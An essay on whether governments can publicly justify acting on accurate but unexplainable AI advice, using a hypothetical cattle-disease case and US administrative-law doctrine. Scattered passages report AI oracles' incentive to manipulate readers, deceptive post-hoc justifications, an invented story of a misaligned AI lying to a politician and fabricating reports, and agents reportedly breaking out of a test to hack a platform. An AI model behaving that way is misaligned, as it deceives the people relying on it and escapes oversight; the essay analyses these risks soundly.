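# Public justification requirements as a barrier to acting on unexplainable AI advice

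## Unexplainable advice and the duty to give reasons

Public justification means giving the people subject to a decision reasons they can understand and assess. Democratic governments owe such reasons to courts, legislatures and the public, sometimes by law and sometimes only by custom. Artificial intelligence makes this duty harder to meet because an AI system may come to give advice that is right more often than any human expert's but rests on reasoning that nobody in government can follow. A leader could then receive good advice but be unable to give reasons for following it.

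Suppose an agriculture minister uses such a system to plan for outbreaks of cattle disease. It recommends slaughtering every herd in two counties where no animal is sick. The farmers will be furious, and compensating them will cost more than the ministry has. But in eleven of the last twelve outbreaks, the system identified the right places before the ministry's vets did. When the vets ask for its reasons, it produces four hundred pages of statistics that neither they nor the minister can follow. She is inclined to believe it anyway, but she would have to sign the order, answer for it in parliament and defend it in cattle-farming areas before the next election.

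### An adviser that only advises

An AI adviser answers questions and recommends actions but takes none itself. AI safety researchers call such a system an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examined oracles as a safety measure. A machine far more intelligent than people could do great damage if its goals were flawed, but it would have fewer ways to do so if it could only answer questions. According to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), an oracle can influence the world only through its user.

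That may still be a lot of influence. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) expect that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate the people who read their answers, and that very intelligent ones might be good at it. They propose two designs to prevent this. One oracle chooses each answer as if nobody would read it, and the other can transmit only a small amount of information.

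These papers raise concerns about how an answer affects its reader. But a minister who is convinced that she should slaughter a herd cannot do it alone. She needs vets and police to carry out the order and officials to find the money, and she has to tell all of them what it is for. *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* is an essay in favour of leaders taking AI advice while auditors watch over them. A reader commenting on it argued that policymakers' dependence on others is valuable, because needing thousands of bureaucrats to execute a policy probably keeps some truly horrible ideas from going ahead. An AI adviser therefore influences policy only through people who must account to others for what they do.

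### Four kinds of unexplainable advice

People use "unexplainable" for at least four situations, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

The four hundred pages may contain a good argument that is too hard to follow. Human experts cause a milder version of this problem. In *Thin Rationality Review*, Gersen and Vermeule (2016) describe "tacit expertise", specialist knowledge that is hard to pass on and always gets somewhat distorted in the process. Government agencies may therefore struggle to explain even valid reasons to a generalist judge. People can at least ask another specialist about a human expert's advice, but they may have nobody to ask about a superhuman adviser's.

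The online essay *The Divine Move Paradox & Thinking as a Species* raises a further difficulty with a thought experiment about chess. A player may ask an AI for the best move only once in a game. The player makes the move without understanding it, cannot handle the resulting position, and loses. The minister could face the same problem a week after the slaughter, when the disease turns up in a third county or a judge asks why vaccination would not have been enough. She would have to go back to the adviser at every step.

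Or the adviser might name the two counties and give no reasons. Many machine-learning models work like this. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, observes that engineers can describe a model's training data, design and error rates and still be unable to say how particular inputs led to a particular output. In that case there is no argument to simplify, or for cleverer vets to understand.

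The case is more awkward if the adviser supplies a clear two-page memo saying that contaminated feed from a single mill has reached these herds. The vets can follow this and the minister can read it out in parliament, but perhaps nobody can tell whether the feed had anything to do with the recommendation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on how AI systems explain themselves, warned that a justification can be deceptive because it may be meant to get the user to accept a result rather than to show what went into it. If the minister repeats the memo, she may in good faith give the public a reason that is not the real one.

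Lastly, she may fully understand the reasons but be unable to give them in public. Perhaps the adviser worked out from intercepted messages that a smuggler had moved infected animals through both counties, and publishing this would expose the interception. Governments had this problem with advice from human intelligence officers long before AI.

Better tools for explaining models might help with the four hundred pages, and perhaps with the bare answer, but they would not help with the intercepted messages. A tool that merely produced more fluent memos would make the problem with the feed story worse.

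### Explaining the model and justifying the decision

The minister might need a justification of the decision rather than an explanation of the model's output, even a perfect one. An explanation describes how the model arrived at its output, while a justification shows why the decision is the right one. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) draws this distinction and notes that a justification need not describe the actual decision-making process. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. One can justify the stop as lawful and safe without describing how the car turned camera images into braking. In the cattle case, an explanation would trace how the model used records of animal movements, say, to produce the names of two counties. A justification would be that the disease is already there and that slaughter is the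 cheapest way to stop it.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, connects this with an older distinction in philosophy between the context of discovery (how someone came to a conclusion) and the context of justification (what supports it). His subject is credit scoring. A rejected applicant might learn from the software that being 55 years old contributed 40% towards the rejection. That explains the score, but it doesn't show whether a bank may lawfully refuse a loan on such grounds. Górski argues that a right to an explanation is worth little unless it includes a legal justification.

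This partly helps the minister, who does not have to explain how the model reached its advice if she can find good reasons for the slaughter without it. *Machine Rulemaking* describes a hypothetical case in which a model at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, flags companies that lend out securities for short periods. Officials compare the pattern with their own enforcement records, find that it holds, and write a rule they can defend without mentioning the model.

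*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as one part of justification, so a decision-maker who relies on an unexplainable model and cannot name the main factors behind a decision has not fully justified it. The legal scholar Mark Seidenfeld, writing about judicial review in the United States, argues that courts review an agency's justifications for its action rather than its motivations. He had political influence in mind. In his view, officials may take politics into account, and judges should look only at whether the stated reasons hold up. If the same applies to a machine's advice, an agency could act on advice it cannot explain and might still fully justify the action on entirely different grounds.

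Suppose, though, that the vets look for independent grounds and find nothing. The minister can still point out that the adviser was right in eleven outbreaks out of twelve. This is a second-order reason, a reason to trust the source of a decision. "The disease has reached these herds" would be a first-order reason, one that bears on whether this decision is right. (Lawyers do not all use the terms alike. Tushnet (2026), in *First-, Second-, and Third-Order Reasons in Legal Institutions, with First Amendment Examples*, uses "second-order" for rules that tell officials to disregard something relevant, such as the likely reaction of a hostile crowd when they decide whether to allow a demonstration in a park.)

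*Machine Rulemaking* also imagines an agency that has only second-order reasons. A model at the US Food and Drug Administration predicts that oral drugs with a certain type of chemical structure and certain ingredients are extremely likely to cause serious harm to children. The agency does not know why this combination should be dangerous, and its historical data do not support the finding. But the model has predicted harms very well in earlier tests, so the agency demands extra testing and disclosure for all such drugs. It can tell manufacturers how it built the model and how well the model has performed, but not what is wrong with their drugs.

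Vermeule argues in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* that an agency can have valid second-order reasons for a choice when no first-order reason exists, and that even flipping a coin may then be rational. His argument concerns genuine uncertainty, where nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes. The minister's predicament is different because, if the adviser is right, there presumably is a first-order reason to slaughter these herds, but she doesn't know what it is.

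Second-order reasons also vary in quality. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* gives the example of a system whose makers assure users that the country's best physicians contributed to it, which may persuade people without telling them where the system is weak. A track record, meaning an adviser's measured accuracy on past questions whose answers became known, is better because outsiders can check it. It still leaves people with very little to argue against. A farmer told that a healthy herd must be killed because of its feed can produce receipts from a different mill, but those receipts can't rebut the fact that the adviser was right eleven times out of twelve. Whether people are owed reasons they can argue with is a moral question as much as a legal one.

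### Who can ask, and what they can do

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences if the judgment is bad. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences, since without it the actor is only volunteering information. A minister answers to three main forums, which have quite different powers over her.

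A court can annul the order. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) explains that federal judges in the United States must set aside agency action that is arbitrary and capricious, a test that requires agencies to make reasoned decisions. Under a rule like that, farmers who sue may win without proving that their cattle are healthy if the ministry cannot give adequate reasons for thinking they are not.

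A legislature can question the minister in detail, block or amend her proposals and, in parliamentary systems, call for her resignation. For example, in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Britain's AI minister after OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company's platform. She asked, among other things, how confident the government was that AI developers were testing their systems robustly enough before release. She wanted an answer within two weeks and said she intended to publish it.

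*Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reported that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from members of parliament. Such a rule covers only who writes the answers, and does not by itself stop a minister from adopting a policy because an AI adviser recommended it.

The public can vote the minister out. This is the bluntest of the three sanctions and usually the slowest, and voters need not say what was wrong with her reasons. They may also forgive missing reasons if things turn out well. But a successful slaughter and a pointless one would both leave two counties of angry farmers and no epidemic, so voters could not tell from the outcome whether the slaughter was needed.

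### Believing the advice and acting on it

The duty to give reasons directly affects whether the minister can act on the adviser's advice, assuming she already believes it and it is right. Whether she will believe it is a separate question. Judges or a committee could stop her, or she could hold back because she expects to lose her seat. She might still be able to act if she finds other reasons to give, or if she works in a field where few people ask for them. An autocrat would face fewer such demands, but still some.

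Writers on AI safety disagree about how much leaders would heed AI advisers. Some expect leaders to mostly ignore them, as they often ignore economists and prediction markets. The online essay *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* argues similarly that few people use existing forecasting methods, even though these do much better than most pundits. It adds that when leaders decide badly, the cause is often a conflict of interest or ideological stubbornness, and somebody was already recommending the right course, so one more correct voice would not change much. The essay expects trust to grow gradually, taking perhaps three years even if AI progresses very fast.

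Visible success might instead earn an AI so much trust that hardly anyone would insist on reasons. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* imagines a politician who once dismissed an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician's approval rating collapsed. After that the politician listens, including when the AI falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. Staff and constituents rely on the same AI and repeat what it tells them, and rivals who stop to check its claims fall behind. The post presents this invented story alongside real events, such as the US defense secretary's announcement in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's network. Górski cites a survey of AI in legal practice with a similar finding, that effectiveness mattered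 more than having an explanation where no law required one. This is a single survey of one profession, but it suggests that people's demand for reasons depends heavily on whether a rule requires them.

Neither expectation directly covers the cattle minister's case. Economists generally give reasons for their advice and governments ignore it anyway, so we can learn little from them about advice that comes without reasons. The politician in the persuasion story has reasons to show people, but they are false, because the AI has given him a fabricated think-tank report with compelling graphs. The minister may have sound advice but nothing to show a judge except four hundred unreadable pages and a good record.

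## How courts test the reasons an agency gives

For over a century, American judges have expected government agencies to give reasons for their decisions. Today this duty comes mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how agencies make rules (regulations that fill in the details of statutes). If the cattle minister ran an American agency and wanted a standing rule on slaughter near outbreaks, her officials would have to justify it in writing long before any judge saw it.

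### From proposal to lawsuit

The Act requires three steps, which the legal scholar Pierce (2026) describes in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule, lets the public comment, and issues the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose. Courts have made each step more demanding. The proposal must adequately foreshadow the final rule, and the final statement must answer all well-supported criticism. Since the *Portland Cement* case of 1973, agencies have also had to disclose the technical data and studies they relied on, early enough for outsiders to comment.

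The disclosure duty has critics. In 2008 an appeals court made the Federal Communications Commission release passages it had blacked out of its staff's studies. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now a Supreme Court justice, accepted the order because precedent bound him, but he wrote that nothing in the Act's text supports the duty.

In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel describe a less deliberative process than the three steps suggest. Agencies more or less finish a rule before they invite comments. Companies and interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a lawsuit, and the agency, writing with a judge in mind from the start, words its answers to hold up in court.

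Most major rules (broadly, those with the largest economic effects) never reach a judge, though. *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, found that opponents challenged only 397 of the 1,870 major rules issued from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration. The risk depends heavily on the agency. Opponents took 76% of the Environmental Protection Agency's major rules to court, but only 18% of those from the Department of Health and Human Services.

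If somebody sues, the judge must first decide whether Congress gave the agency the power to make the rule. Bolinder (2026) insists that courts may not skip this step and go straight to the agency's reasoning. Until 2024, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright*, so judges now interpret the statute themselves. They then test the agency's reasons separately.

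### The seatbelt case

The test comes from White's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people without their having to buckle up. Its safety agency estimated these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new president, the agency scrapped the requirement. Carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and drivers could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The agency said it could no longer count on even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, and that the cost of about $1 billion was therefore unreasonable.

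Insurers sued and won. Justice White wrote that judges must not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, but that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A decision is normally arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or gave one so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

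If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, which it agreed were effective. Its statement never discussed that option, and all nine justices thought the omission was unacceptable.

The justices split five to four over the automatic belts. The agency had argued that it was too uncertain whether people would use them. White accepted that agencies must often act on incomplete evidence, but said that reciting the words "substantial uncertainty" is not enough. They must explain the evidence they have and, generally, why they are acting before looking for more. Surveys had found that belt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts. The agency could doubt that the drivers surveyed were typical, but it had overlooked the effect of inertia. An automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, whereas a driver must remember to fasten an ordinary one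 on every trip. William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, found the explanation adequate, if "by no means a model", and added that a new administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one.

### Reasons given at the time

Lawyers defending the decision told the Supreme Court that there were good reasons not to require airbags, such as the difficulty of putting them in small cars. White refused to consider these reasons because the agency had not given them. He was applying the *Chenery* rule, named after a case that reached the Court twice in the 1940s, which says that judges may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency itself stated. Judges will accept an unclear explanation if they can discern the agency's reasoning, but they will not supply missing reasons. The law was once much more lenient. Pierce describes a 1935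 case in which the Court upheld an agency's action merely because its lawyer could suggest a plausible justification.

The requirement to have adequate reasons when issuing a rule may be the hardest part of the test for officials who act on advice they cannot explain. Even if they are right and somebody works out why a year later, that explanation will not save the decision in court.

As Seidenfeld argues, judges do not usually ask whether an agency's stated reasons were the ones that motivated its officials. In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Supreme Court (2019) confirmed that a court may not reject an agency's reasons just because officials also had unstated reasons, including political ones. But it ruled against the agency for giving a false reason.

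The Secretary of Commerce wanted the 2020 census to ask people whether they were citizens. He said that the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But internal documents showed that he had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing from that time mentions voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director tried and failed to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Department of Justice to request the data. The secretary then contacted the Attorney General himself. The Department of Justice sent a request that drew heavily on contributions from the secretary's staff, and then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

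The justices concluded that the voting-rights reason, the only one the secretary had given, "seems to have been contrived". They held that agencies must explain their decisions so that courts and the public can scrutinise genuine reasons, and that accepting invented ones would defeat this purpose. The ruling applied the law on pretext, which is a stated reason that is not the real one. That law puts officials at legal risk if they publish a rationale that played no part in their decision, whether an aide or an AI wrote it.

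The danger is limited because challengers have to prove the pretext. Courts normally look only at the official record, and examine officials' thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith. In the census case, the challengers had obtained more than 12,000 pages of internal material. Clarence Thomas, dissenting with two other justices, objected that the Court had never struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that political opponents would now allege pretext all the time.

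Judges have since become more suspicious of at least one administration. They traditionally presume that officials have acted properly, but *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents why courts have stopped extending this presumption to the second Trump administration. An earlier edition (Just Security, 2025) had already counted more than 60 cases by November 2025 in which courts distrusted what the government told them. Such distrust falls well short of a finding of pretext, but it makes judges more likely to look for pretext.

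### Predictions and uncertainty

The secretary lost the census case even though the Supreme Court accepted that his choice was reasonable. Statisticians at the Census Bureau had advised him against the citizenship question. They wanted to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people with a statistical model, and they were highly confident they could make it accurate. But they had not built the model yet, and they admitted they would probably never have good enough data to test it. The Court held that the secretary was entitled to choose between reasonable options under uncertainty. He had to consider his experts' advice and give reasons, but he did not have to follow their recommendation.

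Courts are particularly reluctant to second-guess scientific predictions. *Machine Rulemaking* cites two well-known examples. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted an agency's assumption that no nuclear waste would leak from long-term storage. In *Marsh* (1989), it let an agency rely on its own experts' analysis of a dam's environmental effects, although other specialists disagreed. In both cases, however, the Court had an analysis to defer to. An agency whose prediction came from an opaque model might have much less analysis to show a court.

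Gersen and Vermeule think *Baltimore Gas* represents the law far better than *State Farm* does. They counted 64 cases since 1982 in which the Supreme Court decided whether an agency had been arbitrary, and the agency lost only five. They also think the Court is right to be lenient. Agencies run short of time, money and information, so they may have good reasons to choose an option without comparing it with the others. Judges often imagine instead that a rational agency compares all the options, picks the best and explains why. Gersen and Vermeule would require only that an agency act on reasons, including second-order reasons for choosing without a full comparison. A court would then strike down a decision only if the agency could not justify it even as a sensible response to its own ignorance.

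Vermeule's separate article goes further and defends the coin flip. A court that demands a first-order reason where none exists is in effect asking the agency to invent one.

These views are closer to *State Farm* than they look. White also accepted that an agency may act without direct evidence, and like Gersen and Vermeule, he required it to do more than mention uncertainty. They disagree about how much more it must say. White expected the agency to address the evidence it had and the obvious alternatives, while Gersen and Vermeule would more readily accept that it had good reason to stop investigating.

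The figure of five losses in 64 cases also covers only the Supreme Court, which hears a small and unusual selection of cases. Agencies do much worse in the lower courts.

### Rulings since 2024

The Supreme Court shows no sign of abandoning the duty to give reasons. According to Pierce, the Court called the duty important in *Loper Bright* and relied on the related duty to explain a change of position in a unanimous 2025 decision about the Food and Drug Administration. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), it suspended an Environmental Protection Agency plan to reduce air pollution that drifts across state borders, because the agency had probably failed to answer commenters who asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out. *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (Revesz, 2025) lists this ruling among the growing hurdles that regulations face.

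Pierce nevertheless warns that the Court could overrule *State Farm*. Most of the current justices interpret statutes by their text, and the only text in the Act that supports the test is the undefined phrase "arbitrary, capricious". When Congress passed the Act, the latest Supreme Court decision on that phrase was the lenient one from 1935. Pierce hopes the justices will keep the test. Each new president now tries to reverse the last one's policies, and Pierce thinks the country will swing between extremes unless courts demand evidence for such reversals. He would even extend that requirement to the president, whom the Act does not cover.

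A change of doctrine might affect results less than lawyers expect. *Deference Realities* (2026) used language models to classify the outcomes of about 500,000 published federal cases going back to 1875. Agencies did not consistently win more often in periods when judges were supposed to defer more to their reading of the law. The article suggests that judges are too busy to redo most agencies' work under any doctrine, and that in the few cases they care about they can usually reach the result they want. It acknowledges that agencies may also take bolder positions when they expect deference, which would hide any effect of deference on how often they win. The study concerns deference on questions of law, so it is only indirect evidence about how judges treat an agency's factual reasoning.

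### How often agencies lose

Davis Noll (2021), in *Tired of Winning*, reports that agencies historically won about 70% of the challenges to their actions, while the first Trump administration won 23%. Her figures come from a tracker she ran at the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University. Two defenders of the administration, quoted in The Salt Lake Tribune (2020), objected that the tracker counted a case as a loss if the court found any flaw, even though courts often find flaws and still let the policy go ahead.

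Dimenstein and colleagues show how much such choices matter. Of the 320 major rules on which at least one court had given an opinion, 49% survived completely. The survival rate was 63% for the Clinton administration's rules and 31% for the first Trump administration's. The Environmental Protection Agency's rate was only 36%, but it rises to 62% if one includes mixed results in which the court left the rule in force while the agency repaired it. The first Trump administration did badly on either institute count, and early figures for the Biden administration were better but still below the previous highs.

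Bad reasoning accounts for only some of these defeats. Davis Noll found that by far the largest group of losses came from agencies doing things no statute allowed. Others had skipped the comment period. Those that lost over their reasons had typically repealed a rule that an earlier analysis had found to be worth its cost, and had ignored the benefits the public would lose. Agencies' win rate was low whatever the complaint. An analysis in Bloomberg Law put it at 24% for failures of notice and comment and 30% for disputes over statutory authority.

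*In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals* (Bayles, 2026) reviewed more than 400 lawsuits and found that the second Trump administration also lost almost two for every one it won, though it did better on appeal. The lawsuits include many kinds of dispute besides challenges to rules, so this figure is not comparable with the 23%. Just Security's count of cases with findings of arbitrary and capricious conduct rose from 52 in September 2025 to 68 by November 20. In a later ruling of this kind, on November 16, 2026, a federal judge struck down a rule that drastically shortened visas for foreign students, researchers, teachers and journalists (Raw Story, *Judge thrashes DHS' 'arbitrary and capricious' gambit to choke off foreign student*, 2026).

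### What a loss costs

An agency that loses over its reasons can usually try again. The court sends the matter back and either annuls the rule or leaves it in force while the agency prepares a better explanation. Having to reconsider can change a policy as well as delay it. In the seatbelt case, Rehnquist's partial dissent noted that the agency could still scrap the whole requirement if it gave a rational explanation. The Department of Justice later told the Supreme Court that the Secretary of Transportation had instead adopted a new rule requiring automatic protection in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986.

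Lawsuits also take time and often end without a clear winner. In July 2025, 21 states challenged a new federal rule on health insurance. In October the judge refused to suspend the rule, and he did not decide the main dispute until August 2026, when he ruled partly for each side (Gorton, 2026, *State of California, et al. v. Robert F. Kennedy, Jr*).

The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may annul a rule for everyone, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If the Court decides they may not, an agency that loses a case might be able to keep applying its rule to people who did not sue.

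But a second chance is of little use if the decision cannot wait. The census ruling left the secretary free to come back with an honest reason, but SCOTUSblog reported that day that the government had repeatedly said it needed to finalise the questionnaire by the end of the month, only days away. The 2020 census went ahead without the question. An agency trying to contain a cattle disease outbreak could be in the same position, since a court order that delayed the slaughter by a few months would decide the matter.

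## Defending a rule that rests on a model nobody can explain

An agency that follows a model's advice must justify its rule in writing, like any other agency. *Machine Rulemaking* uses three hypothetical rules to explore how well an agency could do this. The rules differ mainly in how much officials could say in their favor without mentioning the model.

### Three hypothetical rules

The securities regulator's officials checked the model's finding against their own records, so they would have little trouble defending their disclosure rule. They can defend it as if they had noticed the pattern themselves.

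The Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, would find it harder. It has a large backlog, and people whose claims go to a hearing may wait more than two years. In the hypothetical case, it trains a model on old claims and officials' decisions on them. When the model rates a claim as very likely or very unlikely to succeed, it is as accurate in tests as human decision-makers. The agency then issues a rule under which the model approves the claims most likely to succeed on its own and sends the least likely to the back of the queue. Officials can explain why they want this system, but not why it sent a particular person's claim to the back.

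The drug regulator's model only gives advice, but the rule based on it is the hardest to defend. The agency trains the model on reports of harm that patients, doctors and manufacturers send in once a drug is on sale, then tries it on a range of hypothetical drugs. Officials can neither explain nor confirm the model's warning that a certain combination of features makes drugs dangerous to children, so they can defend the rule only by citing the model's good results in earlier tests.

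### The argument for upholding such rules

Coglianese and Lehr (2018), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, argue that an agency can satisfy the law by explaining a model's purpose, design and basic functioning. They deliberately consider the hardest case, in which the model's output is the only justification for the government's action. An official's signature doesn't change their analysis if the official has no independent reason for the decision. By that standard, the drug rule rests entirely on the model, even though the model's role was only advisory.

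Officials may also sign off on an AI tool's recommendations without exercising much independent judgment. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, when two federal agencies used an AI tool called SweetREX to help cut regulations, staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with its recommendations.

Coglianese and Lehr point out how little courts ask of human officials. They conclude that if judges do not need to see into officials' minds, judges should not worry much about being unable to see into a model. In their view, the agency still has to defend its choice of tool, and they compare the model to a thermometer. An inspector who penalises somebody for storing food too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate and that the inspector used it properly.

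An agency would similarly have to show that its model pursues a lawful goal, that it works, and that officials use it as intended. It would also have to justify the designers' main choices, such as which outcome the model predicts, and answer serious public comments. Coglianese and Lehr expect judges to be lenient, because judges already defer to agencies on technical predictions and these models are built to predict. *Machine Rulemaking* also discusses the work of Cameron Averill, another legal scholar who thinks such "systemic reasons" for using an algorithm should be enough.

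The same reasoning applies to many uses of AI that never reach a judge. Coglianese and Lehr point out that American courts generally do not review an agency's choice of whom to inspect. The securities regulator could therefore have used its model to pick companies for investigation without explaining anything.

The thermometer comparison makes the drug rule look easier to defend than it is. An inspector who doubts a reading can check it with a second thermometer, and everybody knows that warm food spoils. The drug agency has no way other than the model to measure the danger of a drug that may not exist yet.

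### The whales of Cook Inlet

Both sides of this dispute claim support from *Alaska v. Lubchenco*, a case about a conventional statistical model. Between 1994 and 1998, hunters killed nearly half of the 650 beluga whales left in Alaska's Cook Inlet. The National Marine Fisheries Service expected the population to grow by 2% to 6% a year once hunting restrictions began in 1999, but it did not. The agency built a model that estimated a 26% risk of extinction within 100 years, and it listed the whales as endangered in 2008. Alaska sued, arguing among other things that the model's assumptions were arbitrary.

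Judge Lamberth (2011), in *State of Alaska v. Lubchenco et al*, ruled for the agency. Coglianese and Lehr emphasise that he relied on how the agency had built and tested the model. In their reading, he did not examine its inner workings or ask why it performed well. Independent scientists, including some from Alaska's own wildlife department, had reviewed the model. The agency had checked it against past whale counts, and nobody had proposed anything better. An agency with an opaque model could show all of this too.

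*Machine Rulemaking* replies that the judge could discuss this model because each part of it stood for something real, such as the number of belugas that killer whales eat. The opinion supports this. Alaska objected that the agency was looking too far ahead, and Lamberth answered that belugas often live for more than 60 years, so even a small population is very unlikely to vanish within 50 years. Alaska questioned the agency's assumption that the inlet could support 1,300 whales, and he traced the number to a survey from 1979. Alaska also argued that the population needed years to recover from the loss of so many adults, and he found that the model already allowed for this.

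A judge could not have this kind of discussion about the drug model. Lawyers might argue over which optimisation algorithm (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training) the engineers should have used, but the judge would learn nothing about drugs or children from the answer.

The whale case is also a weaker precedent for the drug rule than Coglianese and Lehr suggest, for reasons unrelated to opacity. The Endangered Species Act requires decisions based on the best available data, so Lamberth could forgive flaws in a model when Alaska had no better one. Besides the model, the agency had fourteen years of aerial surveys showing that the whales were not recovering, and officials had found that all five of the Act's grounds for listing a species applied to some extent. The drug agency has nothing comparable to the aerial surveys.

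### Testing the drug rule

Under *State Farm*, the drug agency would need a rational connection between its evidence and its rule. Its evidence is that the model did well on past questions, presumably about drugs that people had already taken. The rule covers drugs with a combination of features that may be rare or new. The connection therefore depends on whether the model is as reliable for these drugs as it was for those it was tested on.

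Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, sees a model's opacity as a serious weakness. She agrees with Coglianese and Lehr that agencies can explain a great deal, including what a model predicts, what information it uses, where its training data came from and how it performed in tests. Outsiders can use these explanations to catch bias or carelessness, but the explanations are much less help in predicting how the model will behave in unusual cases. People can read an ordinary rule and think of situations where it would go wrong, but they cannot do this with an opaque model.

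Strandburg gives the example of an opaque model for identifying which pneumonia patients needed care most urgently. It did very well in tests. Researchers also used the same data to build a simpler, less accurate model that they could read, and found that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had routinely put these patients in intensive care, so most had recovered and the data made asthma look harmless. The opaque model had presumably picked up the same error, and perhaps others that nobody could find.

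The reports of drug harms could be misleading in a similar way. Suppose doctors had mostly given drugs with some of these features to children who were already gravely ill. The model might then attribute the effects of the illnesses to the drugs. Tests based on the same kind of reports would not reveal the mistake, because those reports would have the same bias.

A court might still find the connection rational, since agencies may act on uncertain evidence. Because the rule demands only testing and disclosure, the agency needs grounds to suspect that these drugs are harmful, and the model's good track record may provide them. Justifying a ban would require grounds to believe that the drugs are harmful.

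The agency's explanation must also not contradict its evidence. The lack of support in the historical data would matter little if hardly any such drugs had ever existed. It would be far more damaging if many children had taken such drugs for years without unusual harm, because the agency would then have to explain why it trusted a prediction over its own records.

The explanation also cannot be wildly implausible, but a strange finding can pass this part of the test. *Machine Rulemaking* notes that these models can outperform older statistical methods partly because they find correlations that no engineer would have anticipated. An agency that rejected every surprising result would lose much of the model's benefit.

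The agency is more likely to lose for ignoring an important aspect of the problem. It would have to discuss obvious alternatives, such as adding a warning label or studying the combination in a laboratory before issuing a rule, and answer serious comments. If a manufacturer's chemists wrote that this structure breaks down harmlessly in a child's body, officials would have no chemistry to offer in reply and could only repeat that the model is usually right.

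Comments about the model itself could be just as awkward. The drug agency's expertise is in drugs, and a computer science professor may know better than its officials whether they built the model well. *Machine Rulemaking* makes this point and expresses doubt that judges should automatically give the agency the extra deference they gave in *Baltimore Gas*. It accepts that the drug agency faces a hard predictive question, which is one of the usual reasons for deference. Some uses of AI would lack even that justification, such as using a model to find the date of a claimant's last doctor's appointment in a file, where a person could look up the right answer.

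### Forbidden factors

Agencies may not rely on factors that Congress did not want them to consider. *Machine Rulemaking* supposes that a statute tells the drug agency to consider three factors, F1, F2 and F3. Officials train the model on data about all three, and Averill thinks this should satisfy the law. But the model might base 99.99% of its prediction on F1 and F2, leaving F3 with almost no effect. It might also infer a prohibited factor, F4, from the other data and rely on that.

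Amazon's engineers trained a model for rating job applicants on CVs that came disproportionately from men, and it marked down any CV that contained the word "women's". They stopped it from relying on certain terms, but abandoned the project after four years because they could not guarantee that the model would not discriminate in other ways.

Tools for explaining models offer some help. Coglianese and Lehr describe methods that measure how much each input contributes to a model's predictions, and these might show that F3 is hardly used. They would be less useful for F4, which is not on the agency's list of inputs. Other methods sometimes expose a hidden factor. Strandburg describes a model that appeared to distinguish wolves from dogs but was really detecting snow, because nearly all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. Almost everyone who saw an approximate explanation of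 the model's logic noticed the problem. A factor that matters only in a few unusual cases would be much harder to spot.

Lamberth notes that the burden of proof is on the challenger, so the agency's inability to rule out F4 may not matter much in court. A manufacturer would probably lose if it could show only that the model *might* have used F4. With access to the model, the manufacturer could run its own experiments, for example by changing one detail of a drug at a time and seeing whether the prediction changes. The outcome could therefore depend on how much the agency discloses.

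Many agencies could disclose little about their AI because they buy it, and commercial licences often hide a model's training data from the government. Arvind Salem argues in The Regulatory Review that this makes the problem of agencies considering improper factors much worse than scholars have said. Large language models learn partly from social media, including racist posts, so Salem concludes that an agency using one would in some respect be considering race.

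Salem's conclusion goes further than the evidence. Racist posts in the training data do not show that race affected a prediction about a drug's chemistry. But an agency that cannot inspect the data cannot properly answer the accusation. It also cannot tell the public where the data came from, which Strandburg considers an important part of its defence.

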